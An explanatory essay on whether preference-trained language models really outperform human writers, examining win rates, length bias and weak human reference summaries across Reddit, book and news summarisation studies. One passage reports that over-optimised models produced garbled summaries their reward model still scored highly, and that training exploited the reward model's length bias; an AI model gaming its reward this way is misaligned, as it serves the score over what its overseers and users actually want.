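# Do Preference-Trained Models Beat Human Writers, or Only Weak and Short Human Texts?

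## The claim that models beat human demonstrations, and two rival explanations

Most of the language models that the public uses have gone through preference training, in which developers adjust a model to produce text that people, or a statistical model of people's judgments, rate above the alternatives. Researchers often test these models by asking raters whether they prefer a model's text or a human's. The model's win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins, so 50% means parity. In the best-known example, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) reported in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that raters preferred their model's summaries of Reddit posts to the summaries the posters wrote themselves.

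When raters prefer a model's text to a human's, the obvious explanation is that the model writes better than people do. There are two rival explanations. The human text (called the reference text below) may have been written casually or for a quite different purpose. Or the model's text may have been longer, and raters may favour longer, more detailed text. All three can contribute to a single win rate.

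### Imitation and preference

Both kinds of training start from a model that has already learned from a very large corpus how to continue text. In imitation training, also called supervised fine-tuning or behaviour cloning, developers collect demonstrations, which are texts that people write to show how a task should be done. They then adjust the model to give those texts as high a probability as possible. Stiennon and colleagues point out two defects in this objective. It does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice of synonym, since both depart from the demonstration. It also rewards the model for putting probability on every demonstration, including the careless ones.

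Preference training begins with comparisons: raters see two outputs for the same prompt and choose one. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any output a single score. If outputs A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that raters prefer A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices more probable. The formula comes from the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons and depends only on the difference between the scores, as Lambert (2025) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

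Developers can use the scores in two ways. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes text, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm makes high-scoring text more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the imitation-trained model. Best-of-n sampling doesn't change the language model. The model writes n answers, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one.

Newer models commonly also go through reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, which Lambert lists as a third main training method. A recent model's lead over human writers therefore can't be credited to preference training alone.

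### Why an imitator should score about 50%

If a model imitates its demonstrators perfectly, its texts have the same distribution as theirs. A randomly drawn model text is then as likely to beat a randomly drawn human text as to lose to it, so the win rate is exactly 50% if a tie counts as half a win for each side. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) rely on this expectation in *WebGPT*, OpenAI's report on a question-answering model with a web browser, when they argue that human feedback is essential for doing better. They add that an imitator might still pass 50% by being less noisy than the people it imitates.

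Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) explain both the rule and the exception in *Transcendence*. In their set-up, several experts label the same kinds of input, and a perfect imitator learns the average of their output distributions. Its expected quality is then the average of theirs, which can't exceed the best expert's. The exception depends on temperature, the setting that controls how closely sampling follows the learned probabilities. At a temperature near zero, the model almost always produces its most probable output, which is in effect the experts' majority vote. If the experts make different errors but agree on good answers, that output is a good one.

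An invented example illustrates how large this effect can be. A demonstrator gives the one best answer 70% of the time and otherwise picks at random among ten possible answers, including the best one, so the best answer turns up 73% of the time. An imitator trained without any preference data gives the best answer every time when sampled at a temperature near zero. It ties with the demonstrator in 73% of comparisons and wins the other 27%. Counting each tie as half a win, its win rate is 0.27 + 0.73/2, or 63.5%.

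Real demonstrators, however, often make the same mistakes, and a majority vote does not remove a shared misconception. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two other ways a model can outperform the best expert. If people write mostly about what they know, the model can follow the lawyers on law and the cryptographers on cryptography. It may also combine facts that no single expert knew in full. So 50% is a sensible expectation for an imitator's win rate, but not a limit. A stricter test of preference training compares the preference-trained model with an imitation-only model, sampling both in the same way and judging both against the same human texts.

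The argument that preference training can go further than imitation rests on judging being easier than writing. *Llama 2* (2023), the technical report on a family of open models, argues that a model trained to imitate human writing can't outperform the most skilled annotators, but that people can give useful feedback on answers they could not have written, much as people who can't paint can still criticise paintings. Lambert likewise treats it as a core intuition of the field that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one. If so, training on people's preferences can make a model write better than they do, and a win rate well above an imitator's would be evidence that it has.

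Some of that gain doesn't require exceptional writing, though. Suppose the perfect imitator writes four drafts, and a reward model that ranks texts just as the raters do picks the best one. The human's text and the four drafts are five draws from the same pool, so the human's is the best only one time in five, and the model wins 80% of comparisons (n/(n+1) for n drafts, ignoring ties). A person who submitted the best of four drafts would have the same advantage over a colleague who wrote one. Such a result would be a real improvement on the typical demonstration, but it wouldn't show whether the model could beat a competent person with time to revise.

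### Win rates on the log-odds scale

Percentages are awkward to adjust because they have less room to move near 0% and 100%. Most adjustments for length therefore use the log-odds of the win rate p, ln(p/(1−p)). A 50% win rate has log-odds of zero, and under the Bradley–Terry formula the log-odds equal the difference between the two texts' scores.

Suppose a model wins 70 of 100 comparisons. Its odds of winning are 70/30, or 2.33, and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of 2.33, or 0.85. If a statistical analysis attributes 0.40 of this to the greater length of the model's texts, 0.45 remains. That corresponds to odds of e^0.45, or 1.57, and an adjusted win rate of 1.57/2.57, or 61%. For a model that wins 90% of comparisons (log-odds 2.20), subtracting the same 0.40 gives an adjusted win rate of 86%. The same length effect lowers the win rate by nine percentage points in the first case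 and four in the second, so the points lost in two different studies don't reliably show which had the larger length effect.

The same scale shows what a change of reference text can do. In this invented table the model's score is 1.00 throughout.

| Human text | Score of the human text | Difference (log-odds) | Model's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual text found online | 0.15 | 0.85 | 70% |
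| Annotator's text, written to instructions | 0.60 | 0.40 | 60% |
| Careful text, written with adequate time | 1.00 | 0 | 50% |
| Expert's best work | 1.40 | −0.40 | 40% |

The model is the same in every row, but the result changes from a clear win over human writers to a clear loss depending on which human texts it is compared with. An average can hide this variation. A study that used casual text for half its references and careful text for the other half would also arrive at 60%, the figure in the annotators' row, even though none of its references resembled theirs. The table assumes that all raters share one scale of quality. Lambert warns that measured preferences may not fit a single scale, and a model that beats one kind of text can lose to another because of taste or format.

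### Three kinds of human text

Much of the human text in these comparisons comes from the web. It is plentiful and free, but it was written for other readers and often for another purpose. A Reddit user who adds a one-line summary to a long post may only want to get people to read it. Nakano and colleagues took most of their questions from a forum where, they say, people go for original, simplified explanations and many questions get only a few low-effort answers. Their raters were asked to judge answers on other criteria.

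Text commissioned from annotators avoids some of this, because the researchers can give the writers and the raters much the same instructions. The third kind is text commissioned from professional experts in the task, such as medical advice from a doctor or a brief from a lawyer. This is a harder standard than either of the others, at least if the expert tried.

That condition matters because the kind of text is only a rough guide to the effort behind it. An expert with ten minutes may well produce a weak reference, meaning a text worse than a competent person would write for the same task with adequate time and instructions. Some web text, on the other hand, is excellent. In machine translation, *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) warns that human translations of the same source can differ considerably in quality, and that comparing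 a machine with them only makes sense if they are good. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of AI models in chemistry and biology, extends this point to human performance in general. Human participants who are poorly prepared or motivated can produce an artificially low baseline, just as poor prompting can make a model look less capable than it is.

When weak human texts serve as both demonstrations and references, a preference-trained model looks good compared with both the human writers and the imitation-trained model, which learned to reproduce those texts. Better demonstrations might have narrowed both gaps.

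### Length bias and fuller coverage

The second rival explanation starts with length, because preference training often makes answers longer as a side effect. According to Lambert, average users often like longer, more complete answers, which can feel more thorough or trustworthy to someone judging quickly. Training a model towards the average rater's preference then makes its answers longer.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the extra length adds. Suppose a patient asks whether two medicines are safe together. One reply says yes, a second says yes and adds the dose above which the combination becomes risky, and a third says yes three times in different words. Both longer replies take more time to read, but only the second covers more of what the patient needs. A rater who prefers the second reply is responding to its content, while one who prefers the third to the first shows length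 bias, a preference for longer text beyond what the content justifies.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, try to make the distinction measurable for comparisons judged by a language model. They treat the quality a judge perceives as the sum of desirability and information mass. Desirability includes qualities such as correctness and consistency, and does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the response, and normally grows with length. Pasting the same answer three times triples the length but does not change the information mass. The scheme is useful, but it doesn't measure whether the reader needs the added information, which depends on the task. Stiennon and colleagues note that the right length is implicitly part of a summarisation task, since a summary trades conciseness against coverage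 and readers differ in the balance they want.

The two are just as hard to separate when the raters are human. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's public platform for comparing chatbots, lists length among the superficial cues that some users may rely on, and acknowledges that a bias towards longer, more confident answers is difficult to distinguish from genuine preference.

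Researchers control for length in two main ways. The statistical way is to fit an equation of the form

log-odds of a win = q + b × (difference in length),

and to read off q, the model's lead when the lengths are equal. The other is to make the lengths equal in fact, by capping them, rewriting the texts, or choosing a reference of about the same length for each output. Neither separates bias from coverage. In the equation, b absorbs everything that rises and falls with length, padding and useful detail alike, so the control may remove real quality too, a possibility that *JudgmentBench* (2026) also raises.

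The two rival explanations also overlap. A hurried writer leaves things out, and that weakness makes the text short. If a study replaces the hurried texts with careful ones, the length difference will probably shrink. Correcting separately for weak references and for length could therefore count the same shortfall twice.

### What to ask of each comparison

How much a win rate against human text is worth depends on a handful of facts about the comparison:

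- Who wrote the reference text, and with what time, pay and instructions? *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks evaluators to report at least how long the human participants had and what resources they could use, and preferably also how they were motivated and how much time they really spent.
- How long was each text, and did the task set a limit? A ratio of average lengths is a start, though averages can match while individual pairs differ widely.
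- Who judged, and by what criteria? Specialists may catch errors that lay raters miss, and a rater whose instructions stress completeness has a reason to choose the longer text. Published papers often leave such details out, as Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, found when they reviewed how researchers in computational linguistics report human evaluations.
- What happened when somebody changed one of these things and left the rest alone?

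The last of these usually matters most. A 70% win rate could mean that the model writes better, that the references are weak, or that raters prefer longer texts. If the same outputs win only 50% of the time against new references as long as the old ones, with the same raters and instructions, the lead came from the weakness of the old references. If the lead survives that change but disappears when the model's texts and the references are equally long, it came from length or the extra content in the longer texts.

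## Summaries of Reddit posts and of books (OpenAI, 2020–2021)

The Reddit study controls carefully for length but hardly at all for the quality of the human text. A year later, an OpenAI team that included several of the same researchers studied summaries of whole books and paid people to write the human ones. On average, raters scored the human summaries well above the model's. Comparing the two studies doesn't isolate the effect of weak human references, because the task changed along with the writers.

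### The posters and the raters

People who write long Reddit posts often add a line or two marked "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") for readers who won't finish the post. Stiennon and colleagues used these lines as demonstrations for their imitation-trained models and as the reference texts they compared all their models with. The posters knew their own stories best, but they were unpaid, had no instructions, and didn't know anyone would grade their lines as summaries.

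The researchers kept only posts whose TL;DR had between 24 and 48 tokens, or roughly 18 to 36 words. A token is usually a word or part of one. The filter left 116,722 posts for training, according to *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024), an open reproduction of the study.

In one post that Huang and colleagues print as an example, a 22-year-old who has been with the same girlfriend for five years has fallen for a friend, has told the girlfriend, and asks how to stop thinking about the friend. The poster's TL;DR mentions, in four fragments, a long relationship, love for someone else, an admission, and a wish that the feeling would go away. It is accurate but leaves out the five years and the question. The summary by a small preference-trained model includes both, which makes it more informative, though it isn't noticeably better written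 and also ends in fragments.

According to OpenAI's blog post about the study, the raters were about 80 contractors. The company trained them, paid them by the hour rather than by the summary, and checked throughout how often they agreed with the researchers. It did this because raters in an earlier project had often given high marks to summaries that the researchers thought mediocre. The instructions defined a good summary as one that faithfully conveys the post to someone who can read only the summary. By that standard, every missing fact counts against a summary. Reddit posters have much less reason to worry about what their TL;DRs omit, because their readers have the full post directly above or below.

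### The lead over the posters

Raters preferred the smaller preference-trained model's summaries to the posters' in 61% of comparisons. That model had 1.3 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. A preference-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters won about 70%. An imitation-trained model about ten times the size of the smaller one won only 43%. A perfect imitator should score about 50%, so the imitation-trained model did not quite match the human writers, while both preference-trained models surpassed them.

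Raters also scored summaries from 1 to 7 for accuracy, coverage, coherence and overall quality. They gave the top overall score to 45% of the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries and to 23% of the posters'. The largest gain was in coverage (how much of the post's important information a summary contains). More than three quarters of the posters' summaries fell short of the top overall score, so a model could often beat them by avoiding common omissions, without writing anything that a careful person would find hard to match. OpenAI reports that the model's summaries could still be inaccurate.

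The raters' preference for the model's summaries may only reflect their own tastes. OpenAI mentions a single group of contractors, whose choices trained the reward model and who then judged the results. If those contractors had unusual tastes, the model's summaries would suit them better than the posters' summaries, because only the model was trained on their choices.

Later work makes it unlikely that this explains the whole lead. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, trained two of Google's models to summarise the same kind of Reddit post. One learned from the human comparisons that OpenAI had published, the other from comparisons made by a language model. Human evaluators preferred the first model's summaries to the posters' own in 80% of cases, and the second's in 79%. Huang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as the judge, and it chose their best model's summaries nearly 80%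 of the time. So the lead persists when the judge changes, and even when the model learns from a language model's preferences instead of people's. But all three studies compared the models only with the original posters' TL;DRs, so they don't show how a model would do against better human summaries.

### Setting the length difference to zero

OpenAI's raters tended to prefer longer summaries, and its models adapted by writing almost as much as the limit allowed. To estimate what would happen at equal lengths, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting which of two outcomes will occur. The outcome here was which of two summaries a rater had preferred. The regression had two inputs: the source of each summary (a particular model, or the posters) and the logarithm of the ratio of the two lengths. Written out, this amounts to

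log-odds that A beats B = q(A) − q(B) + b × ln(length of A / length of B).

Each source has a single quality score q, and all comparisons share the slope b. Taking the logarithm of the length ratio means that being twice as long as the other summary helps a summary as much as being half as long would hurt it.

The researchers then entered the preference-trained model as A and the posters as B, and set the log ratio to zero, its value when the lengths are equal (ln 1 = 0). This removes the length term and leaves q(A) − q(B), which converts back into a win rate.

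Adjusting for length lowered the 6.7-billion-parameter model's win rate from about 70% to about 65%, removing a quarter of its 20-percentage-point lead over parity. On the log-odds scale, the lead fell from 0.85 to 0.62, or by about 27%. Because both win rates are rounded, the log-odds reduction could be anywhere from 22% to 31%. Across that range, length explains a minority of the gains, as OpenAI says.

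If, to take an invented figure, the model's summaries were typically 25% longer than the posters', the log of the length ratio would be 0.22, and a deduction of 0.23 would imply a slope of about 1. The odds of winning would then rise in proportion to length, so a source that wrote twice as much as an equally good one would win two comparisons out of three.

Stiennon and colleagues also report that length explains about a third of the gap between the preference-trained and imitation-trained models at 6.7 billion parameters. This share can easily differ from the 27%, which concerns the preference-trained model's lead over the posters. If the imitation-trained model won about 43% of its comparisons with the posters, like the larger imitation-trained model, the gap was 27 percentage points, and a third of it is nine. Only five of those points can come from the drop in the preference-trained model's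 win rate. The other four would have to come from a rise in the imitation-trained model's win rate, which would happen if its summaries were shorter than the posters'.

Lee and colleagues made a similar adjustment when they compared their models directly with an imitation-trained one, and length accounted for far more.

| Comparison | Raw win rate | At equal length | Log-odds | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
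| Stiennon and colleagues: preference-trained model against posters | 70% | 65% | 0.85 → 0.62 | 27% |
| Lee and colleagues: model trained on human preferences against imitation-trained model | 73% | 61% | 0.99 → 0.45 | 55% |
| Lee and colleagues: model trained on a language model's preferences against imitation-trained model | 71% | 59% | 0.90 → 0.36 | 59% |

In Lee and colleagues' study, the preference-trained models' summaries averaged 161 and 164 characters, and the imitation-trained model's averaged 132. Adjusting for this difference of less than a quarter removed more than half of the lead. The opponents, raters and models all differ from OpenAI's, so the larger deduction doesn't show that OpenAI's was too small. As a crude stress test, we can subtract the 0.55 that the adjustment removed in Lee and colleagues' first comparison from OpenAI's 0.85. That leaves 0.30, or a win rate of 57%,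 so the models would still lead the posters, but by much less.

### How far to trust the adjustment

The regression uses the same slope for every source. That is a strong assumption, because ten more tokens from a good summariser probably contain more of what the reader needs than ten more from a poor one. For news articles, the researchers calculated a separate slope for each model, and the slopes differed. If the right slope for the comparison with the posters were twice the fitted one, the adjusted win rate would be about 60% instead of 65%. If it were half, the rate would be about 67%. Length would explain the whole lead only if the slope were nearly four times as steep as the fitted one.

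The method also needs the lengths of model and human summaries to overlap. If every model summary had 48 tokens and every human one had 24, no regression could separate the effect of length on raters' choices from the effect of who wrote the summary. Stiennon and colleagues chose the 24–48 token filter partly to prevent this. Because the models were also limited to 48 tokens, a model's summary could be at most twice as long as the poster's. The regression also included comparisons between different models, which added to the variety of lengths.

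The best model wrote close to the maximum length, so its summaries matched the posters' in length mainly when the poster had also written close to the maximum. Those posters may not be typical. They may have taken more care or had more complicated stories to tell. The 65% figure therefore covers all posters but depends heavily on a minority of them, and on whatever the slope from other comparisons contributes.

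Sorting the comparisons by relative length avoids assuming a single slope for the effect of length. *SLiC-HF* (2023) tests another way of training on preferences with the same Reddit data. It groups summaries by their length relative to the reference and averages the quality scores within each group. Stiennon and colleagues found that the preference-trained model produced better summaries than the imitation-trained one across a range of lengths. Huang and colleagues found the same with GPT-3.5 as the judge, although the preference-trained model's win rate against the posters also rose with the length of its summaries.

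Another result from Huang and colleagues separates the effect of length more clearly. They trained some models with an optional step that rescales the rewards, and these models wrote shorter summaries and won less often than models trained without it. But when they compared summaries of similar relative length, the two groups did about equally well, so the step had lowered the raw win rate mostly by shortening the summaries. Researchers later applied a more demanding check to legal documents, reversing the length difference so that the human text was the longer one.

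Like any length control, these methods may remove real quality along with padding. That risk is considerable here because the preference-trained model gained most in coverage, and in summaries this short, including another fact usually takes more words. The 65% may therefore underestimate how good the model's summaries were. The comparison may also be unfair to the posters. OpenAI asked its models to write the best possible summary in under 48 tokens, so using the available space was part of doing the job well. Nobody had told the posters about the limit or given them a reason to fill it, so some of the length difference comes from using text that people wrote for another purpose.

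### A reward model that undervalued brevity

The models wrote long summaries partly because raters wanted them, as OpenAI says, and partly because the reward model gave more weight to length than the raters did.

Stiennon and colleagues tested this by having people make small edits that improved existing summaries, then checking whether the reward model scored the edited versions higher. When the edits made the summary shorter, the larger reward model preferred the improved version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for human evaluators (a table in the paper's appendix gives slightly different figures from the main text). The language model learned from the reward model rather than directly from the raters, so its training favored length more than the raters' own choices would have.

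The published comparisons don't show a strong preference for length, either. Huang and colleagues found that the preferred summaries had a median length of 32 tokens and the rejected ones 30. Medians over the whole dataset can hide a stronger preference within individual pairs, since they mix long and short posts. Still, the difference is small compared with the change in the model, which ended up writing nearly as much as it could. Training reinforces whatever raises the score, so even a mild preference for length in the data can make the model consistently write long summaries.

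If the reward model pushed the summaries past the length raters preferred, some of the extra words may not have raised the model's win rate, or may even have lowered it. The regression can't show this because it uses the same effect for each proportional increase in length, however long the summary already is.

### The better summaries nobody commissioned

The length adjustment does not correct for the weakness of the reference summaries, because it still estimates how the model would do against summaries written by posters, only at equal length.

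Stiennon and colleagues recognized one part of the problem. Their contractors had spent a great deal of paid time comparing summaries, while the imitation-trained models learned from free text. The researchers wrote that a fair comparison of the two training methods would have required a similar amount of paid time for writing high-quality demonstrations, and a model trained to imitate those. They judged this too expensive and left it out. Raters could also have compared the model's summaries with such demonstrations, written by paid people with the same instructions and the same 48-token limit. This would have shown directly how much of the 70% depended on the posters.

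Shah (2020) covered the study in the Alignment Newsletter the month it appeared (*AN 116 how to make explanations of neurons compositional*) and pointed out that the reference summaries varied in quality, so beating them did not make the model superhuman. OpenAI also wrote in its own post that its models had probably not reached human level, because the reference summaries were not the best that people could write.

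The post also reports that when OpenAI varied how strongly it trained the language model to maximize the reward model's score, the best resulting summaries had about the same predicted score as the 99th percentile of the posters' TL;DRs. This suggests that, on this measure, roughly one TL;DR in a hundred was as good as the model at its best.

That figure may be inflated, because the scores came from a reward model with a known bias towards longer summaries, and the language model had been trained to raise those scores. When OpenAI optimised too far, the summaries turned into garbled text that the reward model still rated highly. Human judgments were also much less lopsided than the scores. Raters preferred the model's summaries only about 70% of the time, whereas a text that outranked 99% of its rivals would win 99% of comparisons if raters made no errors. Disagreement among raters pulls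 any win rate towards 50%, so the two figures don't contradict each other, but they don't show how far above the ordinary poster the model was. It seems safe to say that the best TL;DRs were about as good as the model's summaries and the average one was worse. How a paid and instructed writer would have compared is unknown.

### Whole books and a length budget

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) took a new approach to both problems. They note that TL;DRs are often not good summaries of the posts, and trained contractors wrote their demonstrations. They also changed how they asked raters to consider length.

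Wu and colleagues told raters to treat each summary's actual length as its budget and to choose the summary that used its budget better. A 200-token summary, for example, needed enough useful content to justify being 100 tokens longer than a 100-token one. The guidelines also told raters to penalise both trivial details and important omissions. With these instructions, the researchers found that length had an insignificant effect on judged quality, and they did not statistically correct the human ratings for it.

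The instruction also seems to have changed what the models learned. The Reddit models had drifted to the longest summaries they could write, while the book models, which also had hard limits, didn't often reach them. The demonstrations may explain part of this difference, because the researchers had suggested a range of lengths for them. A statistically insignificant effect may also still be real, especially when raters must imagine what a good summary of another length would look like.

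The budget's clear advantage over the regression is that raters account for length as they judge, when they can see whether the extra words contain anything useful, so it doesn't need a common slope for all writers. But it is a narrower test. A reader who wants to know what happens in a novel may be better off with a decent 300-word summary than an excellent 50-word one, yet a rater following the budget rule would choose the shorter one.

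Wu and colleagues also ran a version of the comparison that Stiennon and colleagues had found too expensive. They had the same contractors write demonstration summaries of short book passages and compare the model's summaries, then trained models on different mixtures of the two kinds of data. A model trained on 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as one trained only to imitate 10,000 demonstrations. A model trained on 10,000 of each was significantly better than one trained to imitate 20,000 demonstrations. Making a comparison also took the contractors about a third as long as writing a demonstration.

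The advantage of preference training over imitation does not come entirely from careless demonstrations. When trained people wrote the demonstrations, the advantage disappeared at the smaller scale, if the methods are compared by number of examples and not by the time those examples took, but it returned as the data grew. This evidence compares the two methods on one task and doesn't show whether either model wrote better than the contractors it learned from.

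### People who had read the book

To compare the models with people, Wu and colleagues took the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, which were too recent to have been in the model's training data, and had two contractors read and summarize each one. Reading a book took over 12 hours on average, and writing the summary took more than another hour. Each contractor then scored the models' summaries and the other contractor's summary from 1 to 7. Unlike Reddit users writing a TL;DR, these writers had training, pay, instructions and plenty of time, and the people who judged their work had read the same book.

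The largest models had 175 billion parameters, more than 20 times as many as the best Reddit model, but their summaries were still significantly worse on average than the human ones, and by a wide margin. Over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6 and over 15% a 5, scores that human summaries also sometimes received. The paper's abstract describes this as matching human quality in a few cases. Preference training did help, since the preference-trained models of this size clearly beat the one trained only by imitation.

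Raters mostly complained that the model misunderstood the books. It confused characters, attributed actions to the wrong people, and listed events without bringing out what mattered. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned that he had been president. Length probably doesn't explain why the human summaries were rated higher, because raters judged each summary against its own length budget.

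The preference-trained model beat human summaries of Reddit posts but lost to those of books, perhaps because the book summaries were written more carefully. But the model's task was also much harder for books, so the quality of the human summaries may have made little difference. A Reddit post fits whole into the model's input, but books were too long, so Wu and colleagues split each one into about 200 passages of around 600 tokens. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, and repeated this until a single text was left. A mistake in an early summary could pass through every later stage.

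Unlike the human writers, the model therefore could not see the whole book at once. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for a character's hand. The wider chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. Errors like this are weak evidence of how well the model could summarise a text it could read in full. The judging method also changed, from choosing between pairs of summaries to scoring them out of seven, and no single calculation converts one into the other.

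The models beat Reddit posters 70% of the time but lost to contractors. This could be because the contractors wrote better, because the task was harder, or both, and the published results don't show how much each contributed. To find out, researchers would have to pay people to write new summaries of the same Reddit posts within 48 tokens, then have the same raters compare them with the same model summaries.

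## News summaries after the references were rewritten (2020–2023)

In 2023 a team at Stanford and Columbia ran a similar experiment on news articles. They paid freelance writers to summarize articles whose existing human summaries had scored far below a language model's, and they made the model's summaries about as long as the writers'. Raters liked the freelancers' summaries and the model's equally. All the models in this section date from 2023 or earlier, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

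### Highlights and opening sentences

Research on news summarisation relied heavily on two datasets, CNN/Daily Mail and XSum, whose human summaries were not written to stand on their own.

CNN/Daily Mail began as a test of reading comprehension. In *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015) collected about 300,000 articles from the two news websites, along with the bullet points printed with each story. They blanked out one name at a time in the bullets to make questions that a program had to answer from the article. *Abstractive Text Summarization Using Sequence-to-Sequence RNNs and Beyond* (2016) turned this into a summarisation dataset with a small change to the original script, which put each article's bullets back in order and treated each one as a sentence of a summary.

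The results can be hard to follow. For example, the reference for a Daily Mail article about a £140,000 handbag begins with a "rare tote" that shops don't stock and calls it a good investment. It names Hermès only in the last sentence, which lists the brand's celebrity fans, and never gives the price. A reader who had just seen the headline and photographs would have understood it easily.

BBC articles often open with a sentence that introduces the story. To build XSum, Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018, *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*) took this sentence from each of 226,711 articles, used it as the summary, and deleted it from the article. The summaries average 23 words, compared with 46 for CNN and 55 for the Daily Mail.

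Professional journalists wrote these sentences, usually the same people who wrote the articles. Deleting the sentences causes the problem, because a journalist has no reason to repeat the opening's information in the body. One article opened with the news that a man and a child died when a light aircraft made an emergency landing on a beach in Portugal. Without that sentence, the article begins with where "the incident" took place.

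For *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had three annotators compare each of 500 XSum references with the rest of its article. In 76.9% of the references, all three marked some of the wording as unsupported. In most cases the journalist had added something. One reference, for instance, dates a London mayoral election to 2016, a year the article never mentions. Only 7.4% of the references misrepresented something that the article did contain. Maynez and colleagues assumed that the references were true without checking them. So a sentence can be accurate, well written and right for its place on the page, and still be a weak reference for a rater who checks it against the rest of the article.

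### The article's own first three sentences

When Stiennon and colleagues tested their Reddit models on news, they found that raters scored the human-written CNN/Daily Mail highlights below the first three sentences of the article, copied unchanged. On a seven-point scale, the highlights averaged 5.54 and the copied sentences 6.23. The raters had been told to give less weight to how smoothly the sentences ran, so the highlights' bullet style alone doesn't explain their lower score.

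Length accounts for part of the gap. The three opening sentences averaged 475 characters and the highlights 314. Using a regression much like the one for Reddit, the researchers estimated that the opening sentences would have scored 5.68 at the highlights' length, still narrowly ahead.

That estimate depends on which text one adjusts. Among the opening sentences, each additional 100 characters was associated with a score 0.34 points higher, so removing 161 characters would lower their score by 0.55 points and cut their lead from 0.69 to 0.14. Among the highlights, the increase was only 0.14 points per 100 characters, so lengthening them to 475 characters would raise their score to 5.77 and leave a lead of 0.46. Length therefore explains either four fifths or one third of the gap, and the opening sentences stay ahead in both calculations.

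The researchers read individual cases to understand the gap. In 20 of 143 comparisons, raters had scored the opening sentences at least three points above the highlights; the reverse happened in seven. Leaving out those 20 cases would raise the highlights' relative score by about half a point, so one comparison in seven produced most of the gap. Thirteen of the 20 highlights omitted a key point of the article, often, it seems, because the headline had already made it and the dataset doesn't include headlines. Ten contained information that appeared nowhere in the article, and at least three had both problems. Stiennon and colleagues judged that their raters had been reasonable and that treating the highlights as reference summaries was potentially a mistake.

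The highlights were also too weak to be a good test of preference training. T5, a Google model trained to imitate them, beat them without learning anything from human preferences. It scored 5.92 with summaries of almost exactly the same average length, 316 characters. It copied heavily from the articles, which was a good strategy by the raters' standards. Imitation didn't always win, since OpenAI's own imitation-trained news model scored 5.40.

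### Raters who had not seen the article

To judge a summary properly, a rater has to know what the article says. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, tested how much seeing the article affected scores. Crowd workers rated summaries of 100 CNN/Daily Mail articles on a scale of 1 to 5, with the article in one task and without it in another. Across 12 summarisation systems, the average scores from the two tasks had a correlation of 0.93. The average length of a system's summaries correlated with its score at 0.83 without the article and 0.88 with it.

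Raters without the article can't tell whether a summary is accurate or what it leaves out. Yet they ranked the systems almost as the informed raters did, which suggests that both groups were responding largely to qualities they would like in any summary, such as the amount of detail. Liu and colleagues then added the human highlights and a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, and compared them with three smaller models.

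| Source of the summary | Average words | Score without the article | Score with the article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human highlights | 54.9 | 2.85 | 2.94 |
| T0 | 61.6 | 3.33 | 3.24 |
| BRIO | 66.4 | 3.51 | 3.49 |
| BART | 69.5 | 3.58 | 3.52 |
| GPT-3 | 69.5 | 3.72 | 3.76 |

The scores rise with length throughout the table. Length can't explain why GPT-3 did better than BART, whose summaries were just as long, but it could explain a good part of GPT-3's lead over the highlights. It may also explain little of that lead, because the highlights differ from the other four in more than length, and a string of bullets probably reads worst to someone who hasn't seen the story.

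Another experiment from the same year found much less evidence of length bias. In *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) had people choose between GPT-3, BRIO and T0 summaries of recent CNN and BBC articles, with no human summaries included. People strongly preferred GPT-3's summaries, which were also longer because they had longer sentences. But the correlation between difference in length and preference was only 0.17 for CNN and 0.02 for the BBC.

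These results can both be true. Many things affect a single choice between two summaries, and length may be a minor one. Averaging 100 summaries per system removes most of the variation from the other factors, so a slight but steady preference for longer text can produce a high correlation between averages. Neither experiment shows how large the effect of length would be when a model's summary is compared with a good human one.

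### Six freelance writers

Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) set up such a contest in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*. They first had crowd workers rate the existing references and the output of ten language models. The workers judged whether each summary was faithful to the article and scored its coherence and relevance from 1 to 5. Most of the models outscored the references on all three measures. Faithfulness averaged 0.84 for the CNN/Daily Mail references and 0.37 for the XSum ones.

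The weak references also did harm when models were given them as examples. The best model, Instruct Davinci, was an instruction-trained GPT-3 and apparently the version used in the experiments above. Its faithfulness on XSum fell from 0.97 to 0.77 when its prompt included five of that dataset's references. Two older models that had been trained on such references scored below 0.6. Journalists who add a detail from memory usually know it is true, but a model that imitates them has to guess. Over 90% of the unsupported summaries from the best model that Maynez and colleagues tested were wrong.

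To get better human summaries, Zhang and colleagues recruited freelance writers on Upwork who had experience writing blog posts, product descriptions or introductions for web pages. Each candidate summarised five articles as a trial, and the researchers kept the six best writers. They asked for summaries of about 50 words, written as if for a newsletter that updates readers on the news. Each summary took around 12 to 15 minutes and paid $4, or $16 to $20 an hour. The team chose 50 articles from each dataset and assigned each article to three writers. The writers got the full text of the BBC articles, with the opening sentence restored.

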